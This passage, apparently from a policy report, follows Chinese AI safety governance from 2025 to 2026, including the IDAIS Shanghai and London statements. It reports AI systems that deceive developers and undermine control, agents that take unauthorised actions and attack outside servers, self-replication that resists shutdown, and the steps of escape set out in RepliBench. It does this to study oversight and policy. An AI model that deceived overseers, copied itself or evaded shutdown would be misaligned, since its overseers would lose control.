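Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, gave a more general warning at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He said that continued "reckless competition" among countries over AI would result in a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, and that China was ready to help formulate "robust rules" within the United Nations. Ding's choice of subject mattered because he was one of the most senior officials in the country, but he was addressing foreign politicians and executives, not instructing Chinese ministries.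 He proposed no arrangements for an emergency in the passages that MIRI, an American research institute, quotes in its memo. MIRI compiled the memo to show that China was willing to coordinate on AI, which may have affected its choice of quotations.

### The Politburo study session

Xi Jinping made the most detailed call for emergency arrangements by a Chinese leader in these two years. On 25 April 2025, he told a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the party's top leadership body below its Standing Committee, that China should build a system of 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应 ("technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response") to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. The wording comes from the readout by the state news agency Xinhua, which the Washington think tank CSIS published in Chinese and English as *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*.

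According to the readout, the lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. He appears not to have signed any IDAIS statement. His main fields are computer vision and pattern recognition, not the large language models that have driven recent progress. An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk noted that Zheng had previously called AI a double-edged sword and had asked for help from philosophy and law in dealing with its risks.

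His selection is weak evidence of where Xi's phrase came from. According to ChinaTalk, party officials choose a lecturer and then work with him, sometimes through as many as three rehearsals, until the lecture suits the leader's priorities. One earlier lecturer said he prepared for more than three months. The sessions usually confirm and publicise the leader's views and seldom introduce new policy. Xue Lan has lectured at three study sessions, most recently in 2019, when his subject was emergency management.

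Most parts of Xi's phrase predated 2025. The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 called for an AI safety monitoring and early-warning mechanism (人工智能安全监测预警机制). In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI called the 2025 phrase new but found similar mechanisms in China's 2021 AI ethics guidelines. Xue Lan chaired the expert committee that published those guidelines.

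| Text | Monitoring | Warning | Response | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, July 2017 | Safety monitoring (监测) | Early warning (预警) | Solutions for emergencies (突发事件) in complex settings, in a separate passage on ethics | Chinese authorities |
| Zhang Jun, July 2023 | Testing throughout a system's life | Risk warning (风险预警) | Response (应对), a general word for dealing with a problem | The international community |
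| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Testing by level of risk | No separate mechanism | Rapid and effective response (快速有效响应) | All countries |
| Xi Jinping, April 2025 | Technology monitoring (技术监测) | Risk warning (风险预警) | Emergency response (应急响应) | Chinese authorities |

Xi's version combined the three parts in one system and made the last explicitly about emergencies. The change from 应对 ("response") to 应急响应 ("emergency response") is small but meaningful, because Chinese officials use the second term for organised action in disasters and accidents. The TC260 framework had recommended emergency plans seven months earlier, but this call came from the country's leader.

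Wagner and Zhou also pointed to similar mechanisms in the February 2025 revision of the National Emergency Response Plan. They did not quote the plan, so their remark does not show whether an AI incident alone would be enough to activate it.

The readout reports what Xi wants, and officials have good reason to act on it, though it is not a law or a formal party decision. ChinaTalk gives the example of the industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain, which quoted Xi's remarks from a 2019 study session. That guidance came about two years after the remarks, so a lack of new rules soon after April 2025 would not have shown that ministries were ignoring him.

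Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. Helen Toner of Georgetown University wrote in DigiChina that she was struck mainly by how consistent the readout was with earlier party messages. The readout did not mention large language models or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). Wagner and Zhou emphasised that Chinese leaders had never before called AI risks "unprecedented", and that documents of this kind usually give safety a sentence or two rather than a whole paragraph. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment went further and expected regulation soon.

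These views can be reconciled, because Xi was more specific about safety than before but did not give it priority over development. Most of the readout concerns chips, software, talent and the use of AI in industry, and the safety paragraph is only two sentences long in the CSIS translation. The readout does not define the main terms, so a monitoring system could be meant to detect models that evade human control, or deepfakes and leaked personal data. It also does not specify what would count as an emergency or which ministry would respond. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible that the session had covered frontier risks, but could not confirm it.

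Xi also said that AI could be an "international public good" (国际公共产品). The phrase resembles the title of the Venice statement, but ChinaTalk pointed out that Xi meant the benefits of AI, which China would help developing countries to share, whereas the Venice signatories meant protection from its dangers. Sharing AI more widely might make emergency preparedness harder, since more countries would need the staff and legal powers to deal with an incident.

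### The founding of CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is the clearest case of IDAIS signatories building an institution. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI development and safety research network" and describes it better than the English one, because it is a coalition of existing institutes, not a new agency. The Chinese name also puts development before safety.

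Singer and colleagues reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. The British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley in November 2023, and some Chinese experts then wanted one for China. In June 2024, several panellists at a BAAI conference were openly enthusiastic about the idea after Max Tegmark raised it. The Third Plenum decision in July did not mention such an institute, but some people took it as a sign that the leadership might support one.

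Several groups then competed to serve as China's AI safety institute. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent such an institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and that September he showed a slide at the United Nations with a name very close to the one the association later adopted. Because the association was a coalition, the government did not have to choose among the groups. Canada, France and India had also distributed the work of their AI safety institutes among existing organisations.

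The association debuted at an official side event of the Paris AI summit. Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance and Andrew Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. MIRI lists Xue, Yao and Zeng among the association's leaders. Fu Ying is not on the association's website, but she published a newspaper article about the launch and appears to be closely connected to the group.

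The state's contribution is harder to establish. The association's leaders say they have the government's support, and Singer and colleagues find the claim credible, but they could not determine the exact relationship. The official place on the Paris programme is some evidence of approval, as is the participation of CAICT and a second research body under the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development. The Center was a surprising choice because it had played only a small part in international discussions of AI. It coordinates more than twenty industry organisations, including the semiconductor association, so it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests. There is no clear evidence that the state gave the association its own budget or staff.

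Singer and colleagues think that the government supported the association mainly because China wanted a place in international discussions. That fits the association's work, which is primarily to represent China abroad and secondarily to advise the government. The association also describes itself in terms close to official language, calling AI governance "vital to the future of humanity", much as the Global AI Governance Initiative did in 2023.

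According to ChinaTalk, a document from the association's launch listed many priorities, including setting "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Venice signatories, including Xue, Yao, Fu and Zeng, had used the same term five months earlier for the point at which a developer must submit a safety case. The association could publish thresholds, but it had no power to make Chinese companies test their models against them.

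Unlike the British and American institutes, the association also did not test models itself. Some of its members did, including CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They tested for risks ranging from content that might harm China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues found that the quality of this work was sometimes unclear. Members could share their results through the association, and foreign institutes could contact it as their Chinese counterpart. In an emergency, this would be useful only after somebody had told the association. In June 2025, a Chinese developer that lost control of a model would have had no known duty to tell the association, and the association could not have ordered the developer to shut the model down.

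## July 2025: the Shanghai statement on AI deception and human control

In July 2025 the fourth IDAIS meeting discussed the danger that a developer might lose control of a model because the model deceives the people who are supposed to check it. The participants' statement, known as the Shanghai Consensus, is mainly about this danger. They issued it in English and Chinese, and the Chinese title translates as "ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems, to safeguard human wellbeing". A system is aligned if it pursues the goals people intended it to have.

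### From future systems to present ones

The signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts" (IDAIS, 2025). Concordia AI pointed out that earlier statements had described the risks as largely in the future, and it took the new wording as a sign of greater urgency. The Ditchley signatories had mentioned one present problem, that users could easily bypass safety filters, but the Shanghai signatories described misbehavior by the systems themselves.

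A model has the "capability" to deceive an examiner if it can do so when told to, and the "propensity" if it tends to do so without being told. A developer can partly address the capability by controlling who can instruct the model, but this doesn't help if the model deceives people on its own initiative.

The signatories were more cautious about future systems. They saw growing evidence that advanced ones "may deceive humans and escape our control", so loss of control is still a prediction. The argument is that if present systems sometimes work against their developers' checks, much more capable ones could do so successfully. That seems reasonable, although it assumes that methods of control will not improve as fast as the models.

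According to the organisers, the statement supports its claim about present systems with several examples and case studies. Such evidence comes mostly from experiments, in which researchers typically give a model a goal, let it discover that people plan to replace or restrict it, and watch whether it lies or interferes. Critics can fairly object that these scenes are staged and that the model may just be continuing a story the researchers began. It is also hard to estimate from a few striking cases how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use, though even rare behaviour matters when a popular model carries out millions of tasks.

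The concern about deception also came from the Chinese signatories themselves. MIRI quotes Andrew Yao as saying that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", apparently from remarks he made a month before the meeting.

Events since then have mostly supported the signatories. On 4 August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber evaluations, according to Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. The tests caused no known harm. These actions are better evidence that agents tend to exceed limits than that they deceive, since an agent can break a rule without trying to hide it. But OpenAI's agents had by then also attacked Hugging Face, outside any test network, which makes the problem harder to dismiss as a product of artificial experiments.

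### The three demands

The statement first demands safety assurance from developers. It says governments should require rigorous safety evaluations, red-teaming (attacks by experts looking for weaknesses) and monitoring both before and after release. The Venice signatories had already asked for most of this.

Deception makes the demand harder to meet, because a model that recognises an evaluation could change its behaviour to pass. Monitoring after release is more promising because it covers real work over a long period, when the model is less likely to behave as if it were being tested.

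The second demand is for verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Most of the Beijing red lines prohibit abilities, but the Shanghai statement is about behaviour, which IDAIS describes as actions that AI must never take.

With this change, regulators would no longer have to decide what a model is "able" to do, since they could look at records of what it did. But a ban on behaviour gives no warning. If a system copied itself onto an outside server, regulators would find out only when the copy was already running. Governments would still need tests of ability to know which systems to watch, so the Shanghai lines work better as an addition to the Beijing ones than as a replacement.

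It is also unclear how one country would verify that a system in another had never crossed a line. Proving this would require complete records, which the developer keeps. A year later, Dong, a fellow at Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, wrote that verifiable safety "is still at an early stage". The signatories were therefore asking states to commit to lines before anyone could fully verify compliance. This is defensible because governments are more likely to pay for verification methods once they have promised to use them, but in the meantime each state would have to rely on the others' word.

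The third demand is for research into systems that are safe by design, with safety built in from the start rather than added to a finished model. If deceptive models can pass tests, it makes sense to look for ways to build models that do not deceive. No existing method does this reliably, so the demand is mostly a request for investment.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the meeting's hosts, presented its own attempts the day after the meeting ended, when its director, Zhou Bowen, announced a set of projects called SafeWork. One explores formal verification of code that AI agents write, in which software proves mathematically that the code meets its specification. Another, SafeWork-R1, is a model that the laboratory trained further with rewards for safe behaviour. Its developers claim that this training gives the model "intrinsic safety reasoning", according to Concordia AI.

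Both projects are useful, but neither comes close to what the signatories wanted. A proof that code is correct shows nothing about the intentions of the model that wrote it. Training with rewards has a well-known weakness, because a model can earn the same reward by being safe or by appearing safe to whoever assigns the reward.

Geoffrey Hinton suggested in his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 26 July that each country do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. His idea resembles the Venice proposal to separate safety research from competition over capabilities. It would require less of governments than joint laboratories would, since no country would have to give foreign researchers access to its best models.

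### What happened to emergency preparedness

The Venice signatories had put emergency preparedness first, but it is not one of the three demands made in Shanghai. Two other measures in the Shanghai statement could support it, since monitoring after release could give warning of an emergency and an international body could pass the warning on. But in the organisers' summary the body coordinates standards and verification, whereas the Venice signatories also wanted it to bring national authorities together to write a global contingency plan.

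The most likely reason is that the Shanghai meeting was about deception, and the participants may have felt that they had dealt with emergencies the year before. There is no sign that they had changed their minds about emergencies. During WAIC, some of them worked on the subject at a workshop called "Early Warning and Crisis Coordination for Advanced AI". Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford China Policy Lab and two Tsinghua centres hosted it. Brian Tse, Robert Trager and Xue Lan, who all signed the Shanghai statement, each head one of the host organisations.

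The workshop's participants came from China, Europe, Asia and the Americas, and worked in industry, universities, think tanks and international organisations. They met under the Chatham House rule, which let them repeat what they heard but not who said it. The rule helps people work out who should call whom in a crisis, because they can admit that their own organisation has no plan. But a workshop like this puts less public pressure on governments than a signed statement does.

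The omission was still a missed opportunity. The possibility that a model could deceive its developer and escape is the clearest reason to have contact points and shutdown plans ready, and the participants were about to present their text to senior Chinese officials. Those officials were unlikely to object to the subject, since the governance plan that WAIC issued that week mentioned emergency response.

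### The Fudan self-replication experiments

Pan Xudong of Fudan University, one of the new signatories in Shanghai, had led two studies that claimed AI systems had already crossed the Beijing red line on self-replication.

In the first, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. They connected each model to software that let it plan, run commands on a computer and read the results, and then told it to replicate itself. They counted a trial as a success only if it ended with a separate, working copy running, without human help. The Llama system succeeded in five of its ten trials and the Qwen system in nine of ten.

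Ten trials give only a rough idea of the rates. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 81 per cent. This uncertainty hardly matters to the question of whether a system can copy itself, because a single success is enough to show that it can.

The second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025), tested 32 AI systems, 11 of which replicated themselves. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. More capable models generally did better. The researchers also reported cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit instruction, worked around missing software or hardware, or made plans to survive a shutdown command.

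The main objection is that the laboratory made copying easy. The models could reach their own files, the researchers supplied the hardware, and nobody tried to stop the copying. Outside a laboratory, a system would have to get hold of its own files, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic keep on guarded servers. It would then need to rent or steal powerful computers and avoid notice for long enough to matter. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, but it was new for a general-purpose model to work out the steps.

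Britain's AI Security Institute tested more of these obstacles in *RepliBench* (2025). It divided replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's files out, installing them on new computers and staying there, and set 86 tasks across these areas. The five models tested could rent cloud computers and steal files that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass service providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

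So the Fudan results show a necessary part of the danger, but not all of it. The objection is weakest for open models, the kind the first study tested. Anyone can download their files, so there is nothing to steal, and a small model does not need a data centre. The objection has also weakened somewhat since 2025, because the OpenAI agent that made an Australian government server run its instructions had one of the skills a system would need to place a copy on someone else's computer.

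Whether the systems crossed the 2024 Beijing red line depends on how one reads it. The rule that IDAIS published allows copying with human approval and assistance, and Pan's team gave both by ordering the copying and providing the computer and software. But a system that can carry out such an order unaided could presumably also copy itself without an order, given the same access, so on an ordinary reading of "able" these systems had crossed the line. The red lines in the Shanghai statement, which Pan signed, concern behaviour, so only the cases without an explicit instruction would clearly count under them.

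Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Shanghai statement, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review backed by many governments. The 2026 edition, published in February, finds that current systems lack the capabilities that would lead to loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The report also notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release.

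The report's finding is more reserved than the Shanghai statement, but the two are compatible. A model can undermine one safeguard in one experiment and still be very far from permanently escaping all of them. The incidents of summer 2026, which came after the report, do not overturn its finding, since OpenAI could still stop its agents once it knew what they were doing. They make the report's point about tests look more important, because staff who do not notice a problem have no reason to intervene.

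### Officials, hosts and the Chinese press

The scientists presented the statement to Chinese officials and executives and argued for a globally coordinated approach to AI deception. In their account, the organisers did not say how the audience reacted, though they had reported enthusiasm in Beijing.

More is known about Hinton's meetings on what appears to have been his first visit to China. Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary, received Hinton, Yao and the American technology executives Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. Chen is a member of the Politburo, which had held the study session on AI in April. He said the city was "coordinating development with safety". During WAIC, Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, who said China attached great importance to both development and safety. Hinton told him that AI "must remain under human control".

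Chinese officials routinely use these phrases, and the official summaries do not specify which risks the men discussed. Concordia AI thinks it likely that Hinton raised loss of control, since nearly all his public remarks were about it. But the meetings show only that officials were willing to be seen listening to him.

The hosts had their own reasons to welcome the scientists. Yao, whose Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute was one of the hosts, said the city could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. The Shanghai AI Laboratory showed its research beside a Nobel laureate. Zhou and Hinton held a public conversation at a WAIC session on 26 July, pictured in the Shanghai government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025). The city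 and the laboratory benefited from the event whether or not anyone acted on the statement's demands, though this does not make the statement less sincere.

Chinese press coverage of the statement was warm but rather selective. One example is *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (古, 2025), an article on Huanqiu, the website of the party-owned newspaper Global Times. It reports that existing systems have deceived their developers and that more intelligent ones might escape human control or fall into the hands of criminals, and it says researchers everywhere must work together. It omits the statement's three demands, which included binding duties for developers and an international body. The article also describes the earlier Beijing statement as an attempt to put a 紧箍咒 on AI, the spell that tightens the Monkey King's headband in the classic novel *Journey to the West*.

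Both Huanqiu and Yicai Global described the statement as the first call for the world's governments and researchers to keep advanced AI aligned and under human control. Their wording is so similar that they probably drew on the same announcement. The description overstates the statement's novelty. The Ditchley signatories had warned in 2023 that systems might escape human control and had asked governments to act, and China's own Global AI Governance Initiative had called for human control of AI the same month. Yicai Global also wrote that the scientists drew up the statement during WAIC, but their meeting ended the day before the conference opened.

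### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, several of the same people backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, released during the 80th session of the United Nations General Assembly. It asks governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure they are operational and robustly enforced. Like the Shanghai signatories, its supporters say that some advanced systems have "already exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it.

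The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who had all signed IDAIS statements. Many of the best-known foreign signatories also had ties to IDAIS, including Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Mary Robinson. Mark Nitzberg, one of the call's organisers, runs the Berkeley centre that helped to organise the first dialogue. The call brought the idea of red lines to a much larger audience, but because of this overlap it is not independent evidence that Chinese scientists in general support them.

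The Chinese organisations on the list are more interesting, because only individuals have signed IDAIS statements. They include BAAI, Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). BAAI's signature is further evidence that its absence from the Shanghai list did not mean a loss of interest. Z.ai's American competitors OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign as organisations, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals.

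The call is addressed to governments, though, and a company that signs it does not have to change anything about its own models. By signing, Z.ai publicly accepted the principle that all developers of advanced AI should be bound by shared rules.

The call also does not specify the red lines. According to the French edition of its website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, the campaign does not endorse any particular line and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. It offers examples, divided into things AI systems must not do and things people must not do with them. The second group includes giving AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons, letting weapons kill without meaningful human control, and using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. The organisers note that their explanations may not reflect every signatory's views, so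 a Chinese scientist could sign the call without taking a position on these uses.

Leaving the red lines open probably made it possible to collect so many signatures. The organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which even rival states can agree. Such states may agree on the general idea, but they are less likely to agree on a definition that comes with inspections. The Beijing list shows how much work remains after scientists agree on the headings. The deadline gave governments about fifteen months to do that work.

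## April 2026: the London declaration on cyberattacks and biological misuse

The fifth IDAIS meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The London declaration is about people, from terrorist groups to lone individuals, who use AI to attack computer networks or develop biological weapons, whereas the Shanghai signatories had worried mainly about AI systems that deceive their developers. Loss of control appears only at the end, among wider future risks. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published the official Chinese translation and the English original on 27 May.

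### Why the subject changed

On 7 April, ten days before the meeting, Anthropic restricted public access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). The London signatories do not name the model, but they probably had it in mind when they wrote that frontier systems can already find and exploit flaws in "every major operating system and browser".

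Experts had sounded much calmer at an event in January. They broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative", according to findings published by the Federation of American Scientists (2026). Criminals and state hackers still relied on phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws because these methods worked well. This is compatible with the London signatories' assessment, which described what the newest models could do rather than how attackers were using AI.

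Mythos Preview does not fully explain the change of subject. The organisers had probably chosen much of the programme before 7 April, and the concern about biological misuse was older. In July 2025, Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi and Brian Tse signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* (2025), which warned that the release of an engineered pathogen could do as much damage as COVID-19, or far more. Two of the five Beijing red lines had also dealt with weapons and cyberattacks.

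Chinese and American participants can also discuss attacks by non-state actors more easily, because both governments are potential victims and neither has to admit that its own laboratories might lose control of a model or that its hackers use AI. A dispute in November showed how quickly discussion of state hacking leads to a quarrel. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Britain of smearing China without evidence, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*. In the same reply, she called AI-related cyber risks a common challenge for all countries, which is very close to the London signatories' "common threat".

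The English and Chinese versions of the declaration define non-state actors differently. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities" that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese one covers actors without government authorisation (未经政府授权的行为者). A state contractor, such as a private company that hacks on a ministry's orders, could therefore fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one. The difference may be an accident of translation.

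Shifting the focus to misuse had a drawback. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control, which the signatories had discussed in Shanghai, was stagnating. The OpenAI incidents of the following summer involved loss of control.

### The cyber proposals

The signatories first want governments to harden critical infrastructure such as hospitals, water supplies and power grids, with help from national cybersecurity agencies and the companies that run these systems. They also want each leading AI jurisdiction to be able to test frontier models itself for cyberattack capabilities. China would have further to go than Britain or the United States, because CnAISDA was not set up to test models. Concordia AI, a non-governmental organisation, launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July 2026, but it cannot demand to see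 a model before its release.

The most ambitious proposal would have governments and developers jointly set thresholds of cyber capability. A developer whose model exceeded a threshold would have to test it before release and, where warranted, wait before making it widely available. During the delay, vetted defenders would get early access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The developer would then open the model to more users, but check the identities of those who wanted its most advanced attack capabilities and monitor how they used it.

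This sequence depends on how fast defenders can make repairs. The maker of a web browser can send an update to most users within days, whereas a hospital may keep equipment running for years on software that nobody maintains. A three-month delay would help the browser maker much more than the hospital. The signatories seem to recognise this, because they also ask for public money to replace old systems, rewrite code in languages that prevent common memory errors, and prove mathematically that important software works as intended.

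The London signatories want a "legal compact" to set the rules on testing and delay, "rather than voluntary commitments alone", but do not specify who would be party to it. In English, a compact can be an agreement between states. The Chinese version uses 法律契约, literally "legal contract", which sounds more like an agreement between a government and companies. That kind of agreement would not solve the Venice signatories' problem, since one country's developers might have to wait while the other's did not.

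Governments would also share signs of AI-enabled attacks and information about vulnerabilities with industry and each other. The signatories call arrangements among the leading AI jurisdictions "essential". This will be difficult for the United States and China, since a government that learns of a flaw from the other could use it to break into computers until it is repaired. Even a public warning can become part of the rivalry. In July 2026 a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry warned of a security backdoor in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic had acknowledged putting tracking code in the tool to stop others from copying its models. In Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global governance*, an unnamed Chinese security expert called the affair an example of Western "double standards".

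### The biological proposals

The signatories expect biological misuse to follow the same pattern more slowly. They write that within two years frontier models went from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on open-ended questions, experimental protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. Controlled studies also found that people wrote substantially better virology protocols with models than with the internet alone. The evidence that models help with practical work is weaker. As of mid-2025, models could help non-experts with "some steps" in a laboratory, and someone with a good protocol may still be unable to grow a virus.

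The declaration proposes safeguards on both AI models and access to them. Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data or train it to refuse dangerous requests. They can also check users' identities and run classifiers to detect misuse. The declaration also proposes that, until society has better defences, only validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, should have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets.

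Most of these safeguards fail for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because users can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals. Data filtering is more robust because the model never learns the dangerous material. An attacker could still train the model on that material later, so the signatories also want governments to help secure the most worrying pathogen datasets. They admit that filtering is "not a durable standalone solution", though it may slow the spread of these capabilities. Filtering would be much less useful against cyberattacks, because a model learns to find flaws in software from much the same code it uses to learn to write and repair it. That is probably why the declaration relies on delay for cyber capabilities and asks for filtering only in biology.

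The signatories' proposal for oversight borrows from biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the danger of the organisms it handles. Authorities would get early access to models that might give substantial help with biological weapons, so that developers would not make the important judgements alone. Testers would have to measure how much a model helps experts as well as novices. A model that teaches a beginner basic techniques presents a different danger from one that helps a trained virologist with the last difficult step. High-security laboratories rely on containment, however, which no authority can impose on a model once its weights are public.

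The signatories' "immediate priority" in biology is mandatory screening of orders for DNA and other nucleic acids. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. To screen an order, a company compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and may also check who the customer is. If screening is voluntary, or only some countries require it, an attacker can order from a company that does not screen. Screening might miss an AI-designed pathogen that does not resemble a known one, but it would still stop many people from ordering known pathogens, and it works whichever AI model the attacker used.

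### From general preparedness to specific duties

The Venice signatories asked states to prepare for severe AI incidents of any kind. The London declaration covers only cyberattacks and biological misuse, but it is more specific about what has to be done and who should do it.

| London proposal | Who would act | Closest Venice measure | What is still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release | Governments and developers together | Tripwires | The thresholds, the length of a delay and who can end it |
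| Domestic capacity to test models | Leading AI jurisdictions | National safety authorities | Whether developers must cooperate |
| Early official access to models with possible biological dangers | Developers and the relevant authorities | Disclosure | What an authority may do about a bad result |
| Sharing of threat indicators | Governments, with industry | Incident reporting | Deadlines and contact points |
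| Early access for validated defenders | Developers, with government support | None | Who validates them, and whether foreign defenders qualify |
| Mandatory DNA synthesis screening | Governments and expert communities | None | A common list of dangerous sequences |

The declaration leaves out model registration, contingency plans and any duty to report accidents. It also omits loss of market access as a penalty and methods for states to check each other's compliance. A government that carried out every London proposal might therefore improve at preventing attacks without being any more prepared to shut down a runaway model.

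The declaration also proposes no standing international body. The only organisation it names is Interpol, as an example of a body developers might work with to identify and deter malicious actors. The signatories may have thought that a new institution would come too late for a threat they expected within a year. But capability thresholds need frequent revision as models improve, and the declaration does not say who should revise them. After more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California on 8 and 9 April, Herzog and colleagues did call for a standing forum in which AI developers and security experts would decide together which capabilities need limits. In July Zeng Yi called for an inclusive central platform for AI safety and argued that the UN was uniquely able to provide it.

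By autumn the American and Chinese governments were both moving to limit the spread of advanced models, but separately, not through the legal compact the signatories had in mind. By June the US State Department had put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced model, according to The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*. China proposed its own export controls in October.

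### Delaying open-weight releases

The proposed delays would apply to any frontier model above the cyber threshold, but the signatories call them "particularly important" for open-weight releases, which are irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, similarly recommends that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks effectively.

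The rule would affect Chinese companies most, because American ones keep their best models closed. An American developer could comply by first giving selected customers access through its own servers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and could earn money in the meantime. A Chinese developer could do this too, but much of its advantage comes from publishing the model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing their weights but gained trust, users around the world and name recognition. A writer for Lawfare argues that the larger contest is over which countries' models other people build on. On that view, a delay of a few months could do lasting harm if developers elsewhere start building on a rival's model and never switch.

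A delay can also hurt defenders. A small water company that cannot afford an American service might protect itself with a free Chinese model, and it is unlikely to be on anyone's list of validated defenders. This is a good reason to keep delays short and the list broad, but a weaker reason to have no delay at all, since attackers would get the model on the same day as the water company and could use it before the company had repaired anything.

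Tsinghua University names two Chinese signatories, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The demand they accepted is just as clear in the official Chinese translation as in the English. Both had also signed the Ditchley statement, which called for registration to cover open-source models. Their support matters because Xi Jinping praised open source again in Shanghai that July. But a delay would harm the two academics much less than it would harm the head of a company. Executives from Zhipu and ByteDance had signed the Beijing statement, which did not call for delays. It is unclear whether anyone from a Chinese AI company signed in London.

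Chinese companies kept publishing powerful models after the meeting. In June, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2, which could match the agentic capabilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In July, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and published its weights eleven days later. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials in Beijing did not see the open release of these models as an unacceptable risk. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese lab leaders also reported no government pressure to close their models.

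Developers have since shown some signs of more caution. Concordia AI reported in September that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that Kimi was restricting offensive cyber use. A staged release is close to what the London signatories wanted, if the developer tests the model and defenders make repairs between stages. It is unclear whether that happened with GLM-5.3, or why Moonshot waited eleven days with Kimi K3.

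The draft export controls of 16 October go further on paper. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that ministry officials justified them partly by the risk that non-state actors would attack critical infrastructure. The draft would ban exports of AI that is very successful at writing and executing malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping from test environments or copying itself. Companies would also need a licence to export a frontier model that has at least two trillion parameters, was trained with at least 10^26 calculations, or ranks in the top ten of a leaderboard, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*.

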